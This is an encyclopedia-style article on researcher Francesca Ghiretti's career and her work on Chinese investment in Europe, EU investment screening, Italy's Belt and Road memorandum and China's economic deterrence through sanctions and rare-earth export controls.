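# Francesca Ghiretti: career, research and public commentary

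## Education and career

Francesca Ghiretti researches economic security and Europe's relations with China. According to her July 2026 RAND biography, she is a research leader at RAND Europe and directs its Economic Security and Resilience Initiative. RAND Europe is an independent, not-for-profit policy research organisation and the European arm of the American institute RAND. Before joining it, Ghiretti completed a doctorate at King's College London and worked at think tanks in Rome and Brussels, a hedge fund and a company that makes artificial intelligence (AI) software. Bristol University Press published her book, *Chinese Investments and the Economic Security Turn in Europe*, in 2025. RAND lists Mandarin, Italian and French among her languages.

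### The terms of the field

Much of her work concerns when a business deal becomes a matter for security officials. Suppose a Chinese state-owned shipping company offers to buy part of a container terminal in a European port. Economists call such a purchase foreign direct investment (FDI), which gives a foreign owner control of, or lasting influence over, a business. For the port, this is ordinary business that brings money to expand and a customer with a reason to keep sending ships. But a part-owner may also learn what cargo passes through the terminal, including military cargo, and may have some say over whose ships unload first in a crisis. Ministers may then come to treat the sale as a security threat, a political process that scholars of international relations call securitisation.

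Governments usually act on such worries through investment screening, in which they review foreign investments and can block them or attach conditions on security grounds. In the port case, ministers might allow the sale but cap the size of the stake or keep the buyer off the terminal's board. Ghiretti has written about a real deal of this kind, and her King's College London profile lists a November 2022 article on a terminal in Hamburg and the Chinese state shipping group COSCO.

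Economic security means protecting a country or bloc from harm done through trade, investment, technology or supply chains. *The economics of economic security*, from the European Policy Centre in Brussels, divides the task into reducing vulnerability to coercion or disruption, protecting strategic industries and securing vital supplies. *European Economic Security Taskforce*, from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that national definitions vary and that the aims range from coping with shocks such as the Covid-19 pandemic to safeguarding democracy. RUSI dates the concept's rapid rise to the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. Ghiretti had already published a report on changing economic security policies towards China that February.

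Suppose the government blocks the port sale, and Beijing responds by holding back export licences for minerals that the country's factories need. Export controls are rules that forbid the export of listed goods or technology, or require a licence for it. Many states have them for uncontroversial reasons, such as keeping weapons parts out of the wrong hands. Here Beijing would be using them for economic coercion, which is threatening or imposing economic harm to change another government's policy. Economic deterrence means trying to discourage such coercion by making it look futile or too costly, for instance by stockpiling the minerals or having a credible penalty ready. Economic statecraft, the broadest of these terms, is any use of economic tools by a state to reach foreign-policy or security goals.

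European politicians often conflate two further possible goals for trade with China, de-risking and rebalancing. De-risking means reducing dependence on a supplier or market that could be used as leverage, without ending trade. Rebalancing means correcting trade distortions such as subsidies, overcapacity (factories that can make far more than their market will buy) and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). In *Countering China Is No Longer Optional*, Ghiretti (2026) distinguishes the two by how to measure their success. De-risking has worked if the European Union (EU) becomes more resilient, even if the trade imbalance barely changes. Rebalancing is measured by trade flows, market access and prices, and it could even deepen the economic relationship with China.

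### Degrees and first jobs

Ghiretti earned a BA in China Studies from the University of Bologna, then an MSc in international relations and diplomacy from Leiden University and the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch centre for foreign-policy research that also trains diplomats. RAND's biography of her omits the BA, but China-US Focus, a website that published three of her articles in 2021 and 2022, lists it.

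Two of Ghiretti's early jobs were outside research institutes. She was an assistant to Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, the Dutch politician who was NATO secretary general from 2004 to 2009, and a geopolitical analyst at CQS, a London hedge fund. An analyst in that role judges how political events may affect investments.

Neither job has a published date. Her biographies mostly list her jobs in reverse chronological order and put de Hoop Scheffer last, after CQS, which suggests but does not prove that she held the assistant's job first. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they share whole phrases and probably derive from one original text.

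Ghiretti did her doctorate in the Department of War Studies at King's College London, where she was attached to the Centre for Grand Strategy, which tries to bring more historical and strategic expertise to statecraft, diplomacy and foreign policy. A Leverhulme scholarship paid for her place, as part of a £1.05 million doctoral programme on competing visions of a "post-Western world". King's lists Maeve Ryan, the centre's co-director, as the programme's director. Ghiretti's thesis, on the securitisation of Chinese foreign direct investment in the EU, won King's Outstanding Thesis Award.

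Ghiretti probably finished her doctorate between 2021 and 2023. Her author note at China-US Focus, which published her articles from May 2021 to May 2022, says she was still writing her thesis. Her profile at Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank that published an article of hers in October 2023, says she had completed the degree, though websites are often slow to update such notes. She also worked as a research assistant at the Centre for Grand Strategy, on economic security and geoeconomics (the study of how states use economic means in their rivalries). King's College London describes her time at MERICS, a Berlin institute, in the past tense, so she returned to the centre for this job some time after her doctorate. RAND and later employers do not mention the job.

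### Rome and Brussels

While a doctoral student, Ghiretti was a research fellow for Asia at the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a foreign policy think tank in Rome. Her IAI profile lists her main subjects as Chinese foreign policy and China's relations with Italy and Europe. At IAI, she led a project on Italy's part in the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), the overseas infrastructure and investment programme that China launched in 2013.

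IAI lists two works from the BRI project that Ghiretti and Beatrice Gallelli produced in 2023, after Ghiretti had left the institute: an edited book of case studies on the initiative in Italy, and a chapter on Italian policy towards China for a network of European think tanks.

Ghiretti next worked as an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), which researches China's politics, economy and foreign relations and advises European decision-makers. In its profile of Ghiretti, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank with which she later became affiliated, calls MERICS Europe's largest think tank on China. MERICS has its headquarters in Berlin, but she was in its Brussels office, according to its profile of her. She worked on EU-China relations and economic security, the BRI and development, China's presence in southern Europe, and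 China-UK relations.

Ghiretti joined MERICS by autumn 2022 and most likely left in the winter or spring of 2023–24. The earliest MERICS piece in King's College London's list of her publications, on China and African food supplies, is from October 2022. Reports on economic security policy and on Chinese sanctions followed in February and June 2023. Institut Montaigne still describes her as a MERICS analyst, which fits the article of October 2023. By May 2024, MERICS listed her as a former analyst, and ChinaFile, an American online magazine about China, also described the job in the past tense.

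Ghiretti also had a one-semester visiting fellowship in the Asia Programme of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank that studies European foreign policy and has offices in several European capitals. According to her China Observers profile, she held the fellowship while working at MERICS, as part of a project called the European Caucus on China. CSIS and King's College London incorrectly give the host's name as the European Council on Foreign *Affairs*, while RAND gives the correct name.

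### Adarga

Ghiretti then worked at Adarga, a London AI company whose software helped analysts in defence and security search and summarise large bodies of text. RAND's biography gives her title as "senior geoeconomics fellow" without naming the company, while CSIS names Adarga and gives her title as senior geoeconomic analyst. Neither title suggests that she built AI systems.

She held the job between her time at MERICS and RAND, so it dates from around 2024. No biography credits her with a publication for Adarga or CQS. Analysts at private firms often write only for clients or colleagues, so her published work, which comes almost entirely from her years at universities and think tanks, gives little information about what she did at either firm.

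### RAND Europe

Ghiretti had joined RAND Europe by 2025, the year of the earliest items in RAND's list of her publications. The four items from that year include two reports in Dutch, one on the security risks of greenfield investments (plants that a foreign company builds from scratch, as opposed to existing firms that it buys) and one on what war economies can teach a country about resilience. A third, *China's Economic Deterrence Playbook* (Ghiretti, Taylor and Ellis, 2025), examines how China practises economic deterrence and closes with lessons for Europe.

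Her title at RAND Europe has changed several times, and biographies online in 2026 give different versions. The simplest is in The Kyiv Independent's author note to an opinion article on Russia's use of gold to evade sanctions. It lists her as a research leader in RAND Europe's Defence and Security group and mentions no directorship, so it probably reflects her first title.

She next became director of the RAND Europe China Initiative. Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy and CSIS both list her under this title, but it is out of date. RAND calls her the initiative's "former director" in its July 2026 biography and lists Judith Huismans as co-director in Huismans's profile.

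The 2026 profile of Ghiretti by the Delphi Economic Forum, an annual conference in Greece, gives her a third title, director of the RAND Europe Economic Security and Strategy Initiative (REESSI). By July, RAND was using the name Economic Security and Resilience Initiative. The Conference Board, an American business research group, uses the same name in its profile of her, but the text copies RAND's almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. The two names most likely refer to one initiative that was renamed in the first half of 2026, since she is director under both and no biography lists them as separate posts.

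Descriptions of her work changed along with her titles. CSaP describes her as leading work "on China and on economic security", while RAND's July 2026 version puts economic security first and China second. The Delphi biography calls her an expert on China's foreign policy, where RAND now writes "China's economic policy". These small edits to promotional text don't support strong conclusions, but they match her move from an initiative named after a country to one named after a policy problem. China has remained central to her publications. A 2026 article in RAND's list, for example, deals with Chinese policy on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

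### CSIS and other affiliations

Alongside these jobs, Ghiretti has held a non-resident position at CSIS, which publishes research on foreign policy, defence and economics. Non-resident fellows and associates write for an institute and speak at its events but work mainly elsewhere. Her affiliation predates her first RAND publications. *Not All Tariffs Are the Same*, her June 2024 CSIS commentary on American and European duties on Chinese electric cars, lists her as an adjunct fellow of the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, which works on technology policy at CSIS. Her other CSIS article, from October 2024, is also about trade and argues that the EU needs other measures alongside tariffs.

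CSIS has since moved her to a different programme. Beside the audio edition of *Not All Tariffs Are the Same*, it now lists Ghiretti, a specialist on Europe's relations with China, as a senior associate (non-resident) with the Economics Program and Scholl Chair in International Business. According to CSIS's *Economics Program and Scholl Chair in International Business*, the programme researches where international economics meets American strategy and recommends ways to strengthen US economic security.

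Ghiretti probably went from adjunct fellow to senior associate in 2026. Her Delphi biography from that year still lists the Wadhwani fellowship, while her RAND biography from July lists her as a senior associate. RAND had only partly updated its page, which still includes the adjunct fellowship at the bottom.

By June 2026, Ghiretti was a columnist for *Internationale Politik Quarterly*, a German foreign-policy magazine published in English. She has also hosted a podcast, *Geoeconomic Competition*. RAND says her writing or comments have appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, Bloomberg and Politico.

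## Interview and case-study research on Chinese investment

In the early 2010s, many European governments competed for Chinese investment. By 2025, nearly every EU country had a law that let it block some of that investment. Ghiretti's doctoral thesis, "The securitization of Chinese foreign direct investments in the EU", was about this change. King's College London summarises her question as how "an economic means becomes a security issue". Her 2025 book covers the change across Europe, and she has also studied Italy, which joined the Belt and Road Initiative in 2019 and withdrew in 2023.

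### Securitisation theory

The Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, developed securitisation theory in the 1990s. They argued that a danger does not become a security issue just by being large. Governments use intelligence services against terrorism but speed limits to prevent traffic accidents, which kill far more Europeans.

In their account, the process starts when a minister or someone else with authority declares that something people value, such as the state, the economy or a way of life, is under threat. This attempt fails unless it is accepted by an audience, meaning whoever can grant or refuse what the speaker wants, often a parliament or the voters. If the audience agrees, the speaker can take exceptional measures that it would have rejected in normal politics. Scholars who use the theory usually study how people came to agree that the threat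 was real, and set aside whether it was.

An interior minister might respond to a Chinese bid for a port terminal by warning parliament that a foreign state could cut off the country's supplies in a crisis. If parliament agrees, it may give ministers a veto over such sales, which would have looked like meddling in private business a year earlier.

Investment fits the theory imperfectly. Officials seldom claim that one purchase endangers the nation's survival, and screening soon becomes routine administration. There may also be no single speech that changed everyone's mind. Ghiretti seems to have adapted the theory to account for this. Her publisher's description of the book emphasises the policymaking that led European countries to adopt screening, and it lists economic and political causes that a strict follower of the Copenhagen School would treat as background. Her approach can help explain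 why warnings about China persuaded people in the late 2010s and not before. But the causes and the warnings grew together, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings themselves mattered.

### The 2025 book

Ghiretti's *Chinese Investments and the Economic Security Turn in Europe* (2025) draws on 100 interviews with scholars, journalists, policymakers and politicians. The publisher says they came "from across Europe" but does not list the countries. The countries matter because an official in Paris, which wanted investment screening early, would probably give a different account from one in a capital that resisted it. One of the five chapters is about reluctance towards economic security, and another addresses the charge that it is really protectionism.

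The book attributes Europe's turn partly to four changes involving China and its rivalry with European firms. China's economic presence grew, as when COSCO bought 51% of the Greek port of Piraeus in 2016, and non-market practices persisted, such as state support that lets a company outbid private rivals. The other two changes are Europe's loss of competitiveness and the use of economic statecraft.

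These causes affected policy in different ways. In the 2000s, Chinese exporters outcompeted Italian firms in textiles, furniture and home appliances, and Italy's governments responded by courting Chinese investors. Lost competitiveness became a reason for suspicion only later, after politicians had begun to describe Chinese investment differently. This supports Ghiretti's decision to study the policymaking as well as the economics.

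In *The EU's Geoeconomic Turn*, Bauerle Danzman and Meunier (2024) consider a wider set of pressures. They note that geopolitical tensions led many countries to adopt such tools, and that the EU, which had long resisted, began building its own in 2017. On their account, Europe was partly catching up with a worldwide change. Bauerle Danzman also endorsed Ghiretti's book as "authoritative". Booksellers quote similar praise from other scholars, but these endorsements are promotional and don't replace independent reviews.

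Ghiretti had worked on parts of the subject in shorter pieces. In 2021 she published an article in the *Asia Europe Journal* on Italy's disappointment with how the EU had negotiated an investment agreement with China. She edited a 2022 report on Europe's dependence on China. In the title of her 2023 chapter on investment screening, she called it "a cornerstone of an economic security agenda".

### Investment screening in the EU

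The EU's first screening law, from 2019, required a government reviewing a foreign purchase to notify the other member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive. The other states could comment and the Commission could give an opinion, but the host government made the final decision. The law was meant to provide early warning, since the sale of a port or chip factory in one country can affect the security of its neighbours.

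But the law did not require countries to screen foreign investments. According to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, 14 member states had no screening system when the law took effect in April 2019. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) adds that Greece adopted one only in May 2025, and that Croatia and Cyprus still had none that June. The law also did not cover purchases by foreign-controlled companies based in the EU, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2023.

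A new regulation closes both gaps. The Commission proposed it in January 2024, and the European Parliament approved it in May 2026 by 508 votes to 64, with 90 abstentions. The Council, where national governments vote, approved it in June. The regulation has been in force since 16 July 2026, but according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026), its main rules do not take effect until 17 January 2028.

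From then on, every member state must screen foreign investments in a minimum set of fields, including military equipment, semiconductors, some AI models, critical raw materials, and transport and energy businesses that the government has judged critical. The first phase of a review may last at most 45 days, while the second has no deadline. Governments must also be able to call in certain deals for review after completion.

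Screening of greenfield investments (newly built plants) remains optional, which could become a large gap. Decode39's *China's investment in Italy enters a more selective phase*, an article on a study by the Italian think tank ISPI, describes a shift in Chinese investment in Europe from takeovers to new factories, especially for electric cars and batteries.

The Commission still cannot block a deal. Parliament wanted to let it decide cases that affect several countries, but national governments refused. Wolters Kluwer points out that the EU also has no agreed definition of a common European security interest, so in the terms of securitisation theory, governments have adopted a measure without agreeing on what it should protect.

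### Italy joins the Belt and Road

Italy signed a memorandum on the BRI during Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Rome in March 2019. It was the only G7 country to do so. The memorandum was not binding, but 29 further agreements accompanied it. American officials warned of predatory investment, and Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte told Italy not to be "naive".

Italy's government at the time was a coalition of two populist parties, the Five Star Movement and the League, and many observers saw the memorandum as a break with the country's allies. Casarini (2019), in *Rome-Beijing*, argued that it undermined European unity. Dossi (2020), in *Italy-China relations and the Belt and Road Initiative*, attributed it to uncoordinated moves by a few government members close to Beijing.

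For *Italy's embrace of the Belt and Road Initiative* (2022), Pugliese, Ghiretti and Insisa conducted 60 interviews with people such as diplomats, politicians, EU officials and port managers. Each interview included a core set of questions, questions tailored to the person's job, and broad questions that could bring up things the researchers did not know to ask about. To reduce the effect of faulty or self-serving memories, they asked many people the same questions and interviewed some more than once.

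They found that the coalition had mostly continued an existing policy. Under Matteo Renzi, the centre-left prime minister from 2014 to 2016, a Chinese state company bought 35% of a holding company with stakes in Italy's gas and power grids. His successor, Paolo Gentiloni, began informal talks on joining the BRI in 2017. The interviewees disagreed about whether Gentiloni meant to join or only hoped to win smaller deals along the way. Mostly the same officials then negotiated the 2019 text, and they tied it to EU rules and projects. More than half of the EU's members had already signed BRI memoranda. France never joined, but it signed deals with China worth about €40 billion days after Italy signed.

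The authors explain the fanfare as political marketing, in which a government designs and presents a policy as a product for voters. The European Parliament elections were two months away. Luigi Di Maio, the leader of the Five Star Movement, wanted exports and investment to show for his time in office, and both parties wanted to look independent of Brussels. The parties therefore presented an inherited policy as a bold new one.

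Interviews suit this question because officials rarely publish their reasons for a diplomatic decision. But the diplomats who described a careful, well-coordinated process were describing their own work, and by the time of the later interviews the memorandum had become an embarrassment. Interviewing several of them cannot remove a bias they share. The earlier deals and the published text of the memorandum are stronger evidence of continuity because they don't depend on anyone's memory.

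The claim that Brussels raised little opposition at first is less convincing. Dossi records that Jyrki Katainen, a vice-president of the Commission, warned before the signing that BRI loans were no "free lunches". Italy also abstained that year in the vote on the EU's screening law, although Gentiloni's government had been a leading supporter of the idea. Pugliese and colleagues call the abstention symbolic, and the law passed without Italy's vote, but it was still a change in Italy's voting as well as its rhetoric.

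### Five Italian cases

*The Belt and Road initiative in Italy* (Gallelli and Ghiretti, 2023) collects five case studies on whether the memorandum had made Italy more vulnerable, covering ports, finance, the media, universities, and science and technology. Ghiretti wrote the chapter on ports and co-wrote the one on the media with Lorenzo Mariani.

The most publicised fears were the least well founded. Italy was mostly receiving investments from China, not loans, so it was at little risk of the debt trap critics had warned of, in which China lends more than a country can repay and then takes over its assets. Italy's state investment bank did raise some money through bonds in China, but these made up only 0.65% of its bond funding in 2019.

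The editors and Mariani worried more about matters that drew less attention. Italy's main news agency, Ansa, had republished articles from the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Ansa labelled them, but many readers would not have known what Xinhua was. Universities that relied on Chinese funding might avoid subjects that Beijing disliked, and research partnerships could give away valuable know-how.

This sorting of risks is useful, but it depends on the researchers' judgement. Although they could establish that a contract gave a Chinese company no control over a port, they could not count the lectures a university never held or estimate the chance that a partnership would leak an important technology. They also expected closer study to uncover more ties between the two countries, mainly in the private sector, and probably new risks.

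### The port of Trieste

Trieste, on the Adriatic, is a gateway for trade with Austria and eastern Europe. Many critics of the memorandum feared that Trieste would become a second Piraeus. Ghiretti interviewed port officials, studied the agreements and found that no share of the port itself had been on offer. Italian law allows ports to be leased but not sold, and the authorities can revoke a lease for security reasons.

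The project, called Trihub, was a set of railway works that the port and Italy's rail network had launched in 2016. They hoped for Chinese investment in two nearby stations, Servola and Aquilinia. The Commission approved the project as part of an EU–China transport programme, and the European Investment Bank lent €39 million for rail connections.

In March 2019 the port authority signed a general agreement with China Communications Construction Company (CCCC), a state-owned builder. Under a more specific agreement, signed in Shanghai that November, CCCC would help Italian businesses sell in China, build the two stations and work with the port on a rail terminal in Slovakia. The port authority and the rail network would run the stations and pay CCCC rent. The construction work would still go to open tender after CCCC had submitted a design.

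CCCC never submitted one. The port authority's officials visited possible sites for logistics parks in China, but the visits produced no results. A pilot scheme sent samples from ten wine producers to China for sale on CCCC's website. In 2020 the United States sanctioned CCCC over its dredging in the South China Sea, and the port authority concluded that the Servola site was too small. Plans for the Slovak terminal, which had been close to agreement, also stalled.

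At the end of September 2020, the Hamburg port operator HHLA bought 50.01% of a new logistics platform in Trieste. A different Chinese state company, China Merchants Group, had held talks about investing in it two years earlier. The two stations reopened in 2021 without Chinese money. HHLA later agreed to sell COSCO a stake in a Hamburg terminal, a deal Ghiretti discussed in her commentary.

The EU's screening system cannot have pushed the port towards a German partner, because it began operating only in October 2020, after HHLA's purchase. Italy's own screening law, the Golden Power, already existed, and Ghiretti thinks that it and the public debate made officials more cautious. It is harder to say which of the other causes mattered most. Pugliese and colleagues note that the lack of space became apparent only in 2020, years after the project began, which suggests that it may have been a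 polite excuse. But CCCC had already let months pass without a design, so the plan might have failed even without American sanctions.

### Italy's exit and the effects of screening

In 2023 Italy's new government under Giorgia Meloni withdrew from the BRI. *Italy's exit from the Belt and Road Initiative*, another study that used interviews with Italian diplomats and parliamentarians, attributes the decision mainly to sustained American pressure and Meloni's wish to send Washington a signal. It finds no evidence that Italy took its new position from the EU. The publisher's summary of Ghiretti's book does not include American pressure among its examples of causes, but her own research on Italy suggests that it belongs there.

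Italy has used the Golden Power more often. Mario Draghi, who became prime minister in early 2021, vetoed five major deals, three of which involved Chinese companies. His government also reviewed the 2018 sale of the drone maker Alpi Aviation to a Chinese buyer, which had taken place without the authorities' knowledge. Gallelli and Ghiretti praise the law's reach and Italy's detailed public reports on it, but warn that its use depends on the prime minister's politics.

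Chinese investment in Italy peaked in 2015, when ChemChina bought control of the tyre maker Pirelli for €7.1 billion. By 2025, the annual total had fallen to about €163 million, according to Decode39. Screening may have contributed, but Beijing also restricted investment abroad after 2017, and the pandemic reduced it further. Interviews with officials cannot separate these effects. A better test would compare similar deals in European countries that introduced screening at different times. Less investment also does not necessarily mean less danger, since one small purchase can transfer a sensitive technology.

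*Rising power, limited influence* (2024), a collection of case studies of Chinese investment across Europe, finds that China gains influence mostly by working through what European governments and societies already want. Ghiretti's Italian cases partly fit this finding. In Italy, ministers used the BRI to win votes, while port authorities chose which projects to offer and found other partners when Chinese plans stalled.

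The two books differ more about China itself. *Rising power, limited influence* describes Chinese preferences as "fragmented and messy". Gallelli and Ghiretti, writing with Mariani, argue that Chinese companies increasingly follow central plans, either because the state owns them or because doing so brings more support. Trieste offers some evidence for each view. CCCC neglected its stations, which does not look like the result of determined planning. But another state company, COSCO, was still expanding in Trieste after CCCC's project had failed. In 2022 it opened a rail service from the city, apparently to carry components for the Chinese company Hisense.

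Ghiretti's main advice on ports, that Europe should help its own companies compete, would make sense under either view. She warns that a Chinese investor may be the only one available to some Italian ports. Trieste, by contrast, could easily drop CCCC's offer because HHLA was ready to invest.

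## Policy reports on sanctions, deterrence and supply chains

Ghiretti's reports for policymakers cover much more than investment screening. In *From opportunity to risk* (2023), a slide deck for MERICS, she compared the economic security policies of Australia, China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. She looked at ten kinds of policy, including export controls, sanctions, data protection and industrial strategy. She graded each policy as strong, moderate, weak, under discussion or absent, based mainly on laws, bills and government plans.

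She found that governments had strengthened these policies between 2017 and 2022, mostly without coordinating. She attributed this mainly to China's subsidies and economic coercion, and to the weakening of international trade rules. Governments had also stretched the idea of national security to include resilience, meaning an economy's ability to withstand shocks.

The slides describe how some countries did this. South Korea monitored any product for which its foreign dependency exceeded 50%, about 4,000 items in all. It did not publish the full list because it did not want to reveal its weak points. Japan designated critical items, asked companies for plans to secure them, and funded the plans it approved.

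Ghiretti sorted the policies into defensive and offensive, but she defined "offensive" as anything with a proactive agenda. Subsidies for stockpiling minerals and sanctions therefore both count as offensive, although only sanctions are meant to hurt another country. Her later work on deterrence avoids this problem by treating resilience and retaliation separately.

In the article that accompanied the slides, Ghiretti considered whether the EU should also screen its companies' investments abroad. A European carmaker's factory in China may pose no direct security threat, but it can deepen Europe's dependence on a country known for economic coercion. She advised the EU to look only at direct investments in selected sectors, and to have companies report them before it decided whether it needed a screening system. She acknowledged that screening would cover only a small part of European companies'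 exposure to China.

She also advised the EU to keep writing rules that apply to every country, which would avoid needless quarrels with Beijing and give the EU more freedom to act. This approach costs more because officials must then check investments in any destination.

### China's sanctions

Ghiretti's second main MERICS report of 2023, *How China imposes sanctions*, appeared in June and was a guide to what was then a fairly new policy tool. China had long punished other countries informally, through boycotts or suddenly strict inspections of their goods. Such measures are easy to deny and hard to challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

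China had been building the legal basis that formal sanctions need. Under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, Beijing can punish companies in China that comply with foreign sanctions against China, and those harmed by the sanctions can sue for compensation. In her February report, Ghiretti explained the law partly as protection against American sanctions and partly as a legal justification for what China was already doing. China's Export Control Law also sets penalties for foreign importers.

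RSIS (2025), a graduate school of international studies in Singapore, observed that China's sanctions were moving "from symbolism to substance" and reaching more countries. Medeiros and Polk (2025) found that Beijing had begun using its economic weapons much more often and more comprehensively over the previous year.

The largest change has been in export controls. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of certain rare earths and the magnets made from them. In October it announced that foreign companies outside China would also need a licence to supply rare earths that came from China or had been processed with Chinese technology, as Chatham House's *China's new restrictions on rare earth exports send a stark warning* explains. Three weeks later, after Xi Jinping met US President Donald Trump, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April rules.

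In January 2026 China used its controls against Japan, whose prime minister had spoken about Japan's possible role in a conflict over Taiwan. It banned a wide range of mineral and material exports and added dozens of Japanese companies to sanctions lists, according to ECFR's *Beijing hold'em* (Gehrke and Schmelzer, 2026). China issued decrees on supply chains in April, and Chen's *China moves to secure critical mineral supply chain with sweeping new framework* reports a further set of 79 articles on mining, processing and stockpiling minerals. *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026), a paper by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, suggests that the United States may no longer be the only country with such an extensive toolkit, as it was for a long time.

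### China's economic deterrence

By September 2025, when RAND published *China's Economic Deterrence Playbook*, Ghiretti's interest had moved from the tools to their combined effect. Ghiretti and colleagues argue that China has no formal doctrine of economic deterrence but does have a coherent and effective system for discouraging other countries from using economic coercion against it. They identify five elements of this system.

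China builds resilience in critical sectors through industrial subsidies and "dual circulation", a strategy of relying more on its own demand and technology while continuing to trade. Interdependence gives foreigners something to lose if relations break down, and China builds it partly through long-term resource contracts. With retaliatory tools such as the Export Control Law already in place, officials don't have to devise a response in the middle of a crisis.

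The other two elements make these three believable. China has gained credibility by retaliating consistently in the past. It also prepares its population to absorb economic shocks, since a threat is weak if the public would not tolerate the consequences of carrying it out. Xi has called for "mental and operational preparations" for a long period of change abroad.

In the paper, Ghiretti and colleagues also distinguish three types of deterrence by what the adversary is meant to believe. Under deterrence by denial, the adversary believes that an attack would fail. Under deterrence by entanglement, it believes that an attack would damage its own companies because they are so closely tied to China. Under deterrence by punishment, it believes that China would retaliate.

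China's rare-earth licences can illustrate all three. Suppose Washington is considering new limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. China mined about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and did about 91% of the separation and refining, so the United States could not do much harm by cutting off China's supply of them. That is denial, but it protects only the rare-earth sector, and China would still need the chipmaking equipment.

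Entanglement could work before Beijing did anything, because American carmakers that buy Chinese magnets would see a trade war coming and might lobby against the limits. If Washington went ahead anyway, Beijing could punish it by delaying or refusing licences. Such holdups slowed production lines at European companies in 2025 as stocks of magnets ran out. Beijing can also use licences to ease the pressure gradually. In December 2025, Ford received some of the first licences under a new streamlined procedure.

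Ghiretti and colleagues see China shifting towards what they call deterrence by dependence, which relies on one side needing the other more. Ordinary entanglement restrains both sides because both would lose from a dispute. But when a magnet order is cut off, the Chinese supplier loses a small sale while the customer may have to stop making cars, so the customer has much more reason to avoid a dispute.

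The licensing system strengthens this position. To get a licence, companies have had to disclose sensitive commercial information, which could show Chinese officials where a shortage would hurt most. RUSI's *Cold War Echoes of Great Power Minerals Strategy* adds that rules from 2024 let China trace rare earths through the supply chain, making it harder to get around the controls by smuggling.

But two of the five elements conflict. China proves its credibility by cutting customers off, but each cutoff gives them more reason to find another supplier. After China stopped rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan built up stocks and invested in other sources despite the higher cost. Xue Gong of RSIS thinks Beijing now accepts such losses to send a clear warning, partly because it expects rich countries to diversify anyway. If so, Beijing may be using up a source of power that took decades to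 build.

### Strategy or hindsight

Because there is no formal doctrine, the evidence for a strategy comes from documents about other policies and from past episodes. Most of the five elements could exist for reasons other than deterrence. Governments subsidise factories to create jobs and sign long oil contracts because they need the oil. Ghiretti's 2023 report offers a second explanation even for the retaliation laws, listing Xi's drive to put existing practices into law among the causes of China's economic security policies.

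A plan written before the events, or a costly decision that made sense only as a deterrent, would be stronger evidence of a strategy. In *Old priorities, new contexts*, the paper that comes closest to supplying such a plan, Ghiretti and Ellis (2026) trace China's rare earths policy to decades of institutional planning. They argue that Beijing sought resilience first and then dominance of the whole supply chain, using control of resources, better technology and cooperation with foreign companies. Over time, Beijing adapted these priorities to new conditions.

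This is good evidence that China planned its rare-earth industry, but weaker evidence that it planned a deterrent. According to Xue Gong, the sector was still fragmented and poorly regulated at the time of the 2010 dispute with Japan. Beijing tightened its control only afterwards, when it also began to see how useful its dominance could be in foreign policy. Brookings also describes a tension in Chinese strategists' debates between opposing American sanctions and wanting to use trade dependence in the same way.

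China most likely built the parts for different reasons and then learned to use them together. The phrase "old priorities, new contexts" describes that history better than "playbook" does. The element of planning has been easier to see since 2020, because China wrote its laws on sanctions and export controls for confrontations with other governments.

Intentions are still hard to determine in individual cases. When rare-earth controls stopped production at some European factories in 2025, the Swedish National China Centre (2025) suggested that the stoppages "might have been" a deliberate warning to the EU. They might also have resulted from a new licensing system overloaded with applications, which would have affected factories waiting for magnets in the same way.

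### Whether restraint proves deterrence

China's record of coercion looks poor at first sight. *Deny, Deflect, Deter*, a 2023 CSIS report, examined eight cases since 2010, including Norway, Mongolia and Lithuania, and concluded that Chinese coercion "simply is not very effective". South Korea, for example, still hosted an American anti-missile system, and Australia did not withdraw its call for an inquiry into the origins and handling of Covid-19.

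Those cases test whether China could make a government reverse a decision, but deterrence stops governments from making the decision at all. Xue Gong argues that punishment is aimed mainly at the other countries watching. If a minister in a third country sees what happened to Lithuania and drops a plan to deepen ties with Taiwan, there is no dispute for researchers to study. A list of disputes will therefore make deterrence look less successful than it is.

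The same gap in the evidence makes it easy to overstate Chinese deterrence. The EU has often held back from confronting China, and ECFR gives several reasons, including the difficulty of uniting 27 governments, a habit of working within WTO rules, and fear of retaliation against European exporters. Only the fear of retaliation would count as deterrence, and it did not always stop the EU from acting. The EU imposed tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and Beijing responded with investigations into European wine, brandy and dairy products.

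The 2025 clash between China and the United States is the most impressive case, though it is an imperfect example of deterrence. According to RUSI's analysis, the rare-earth controls were likely an important factor in Washington's decision to back down. But Trump had already raised tariffs by then, so the prospect of Chinese retaliation had not deterred him. The two governments then bargained, and in the October deal the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and China suspended its newest controls. A commentary from RSIS (2026) describes the controls as both retaliation and leverage for negotiations.

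The episode may still deter Washington next time. To find out, researchers would need to identify measures that officials drafted and then dropped, and ask why. Interviews like those Ghiretti used to study Italy's Belt and Road memorandum could help, although officials may prefer to say they dropped a measure on its merits rather than because they were deterred.

### What Europe could copy

Ghiretti and colleagues think the EU and the UK lack strategic coherence, collaboration and credibility. They recommend a more structured, collective approach to economic deterrence that draws on Europe's regulatory power and innovation, and on other countries' reliance on Europe. That could mean making better use of access to the EU's market, or of European machines that Chinese factories cannot easily replace.

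ECFR reaches a similar diagnosis but puts more weight on punishment. Gehrke and Schmelzer argue that Europe already has strong leverage over China but does not know when to use it. They sort Europe's options into export restrictions, import restrictions, infrastructure and cybersecurity measures, and "wildcards" such as limits on Chinese banks or researchers, and rate each on a ten-step escalation scale from private warnings to a near-total embargo.

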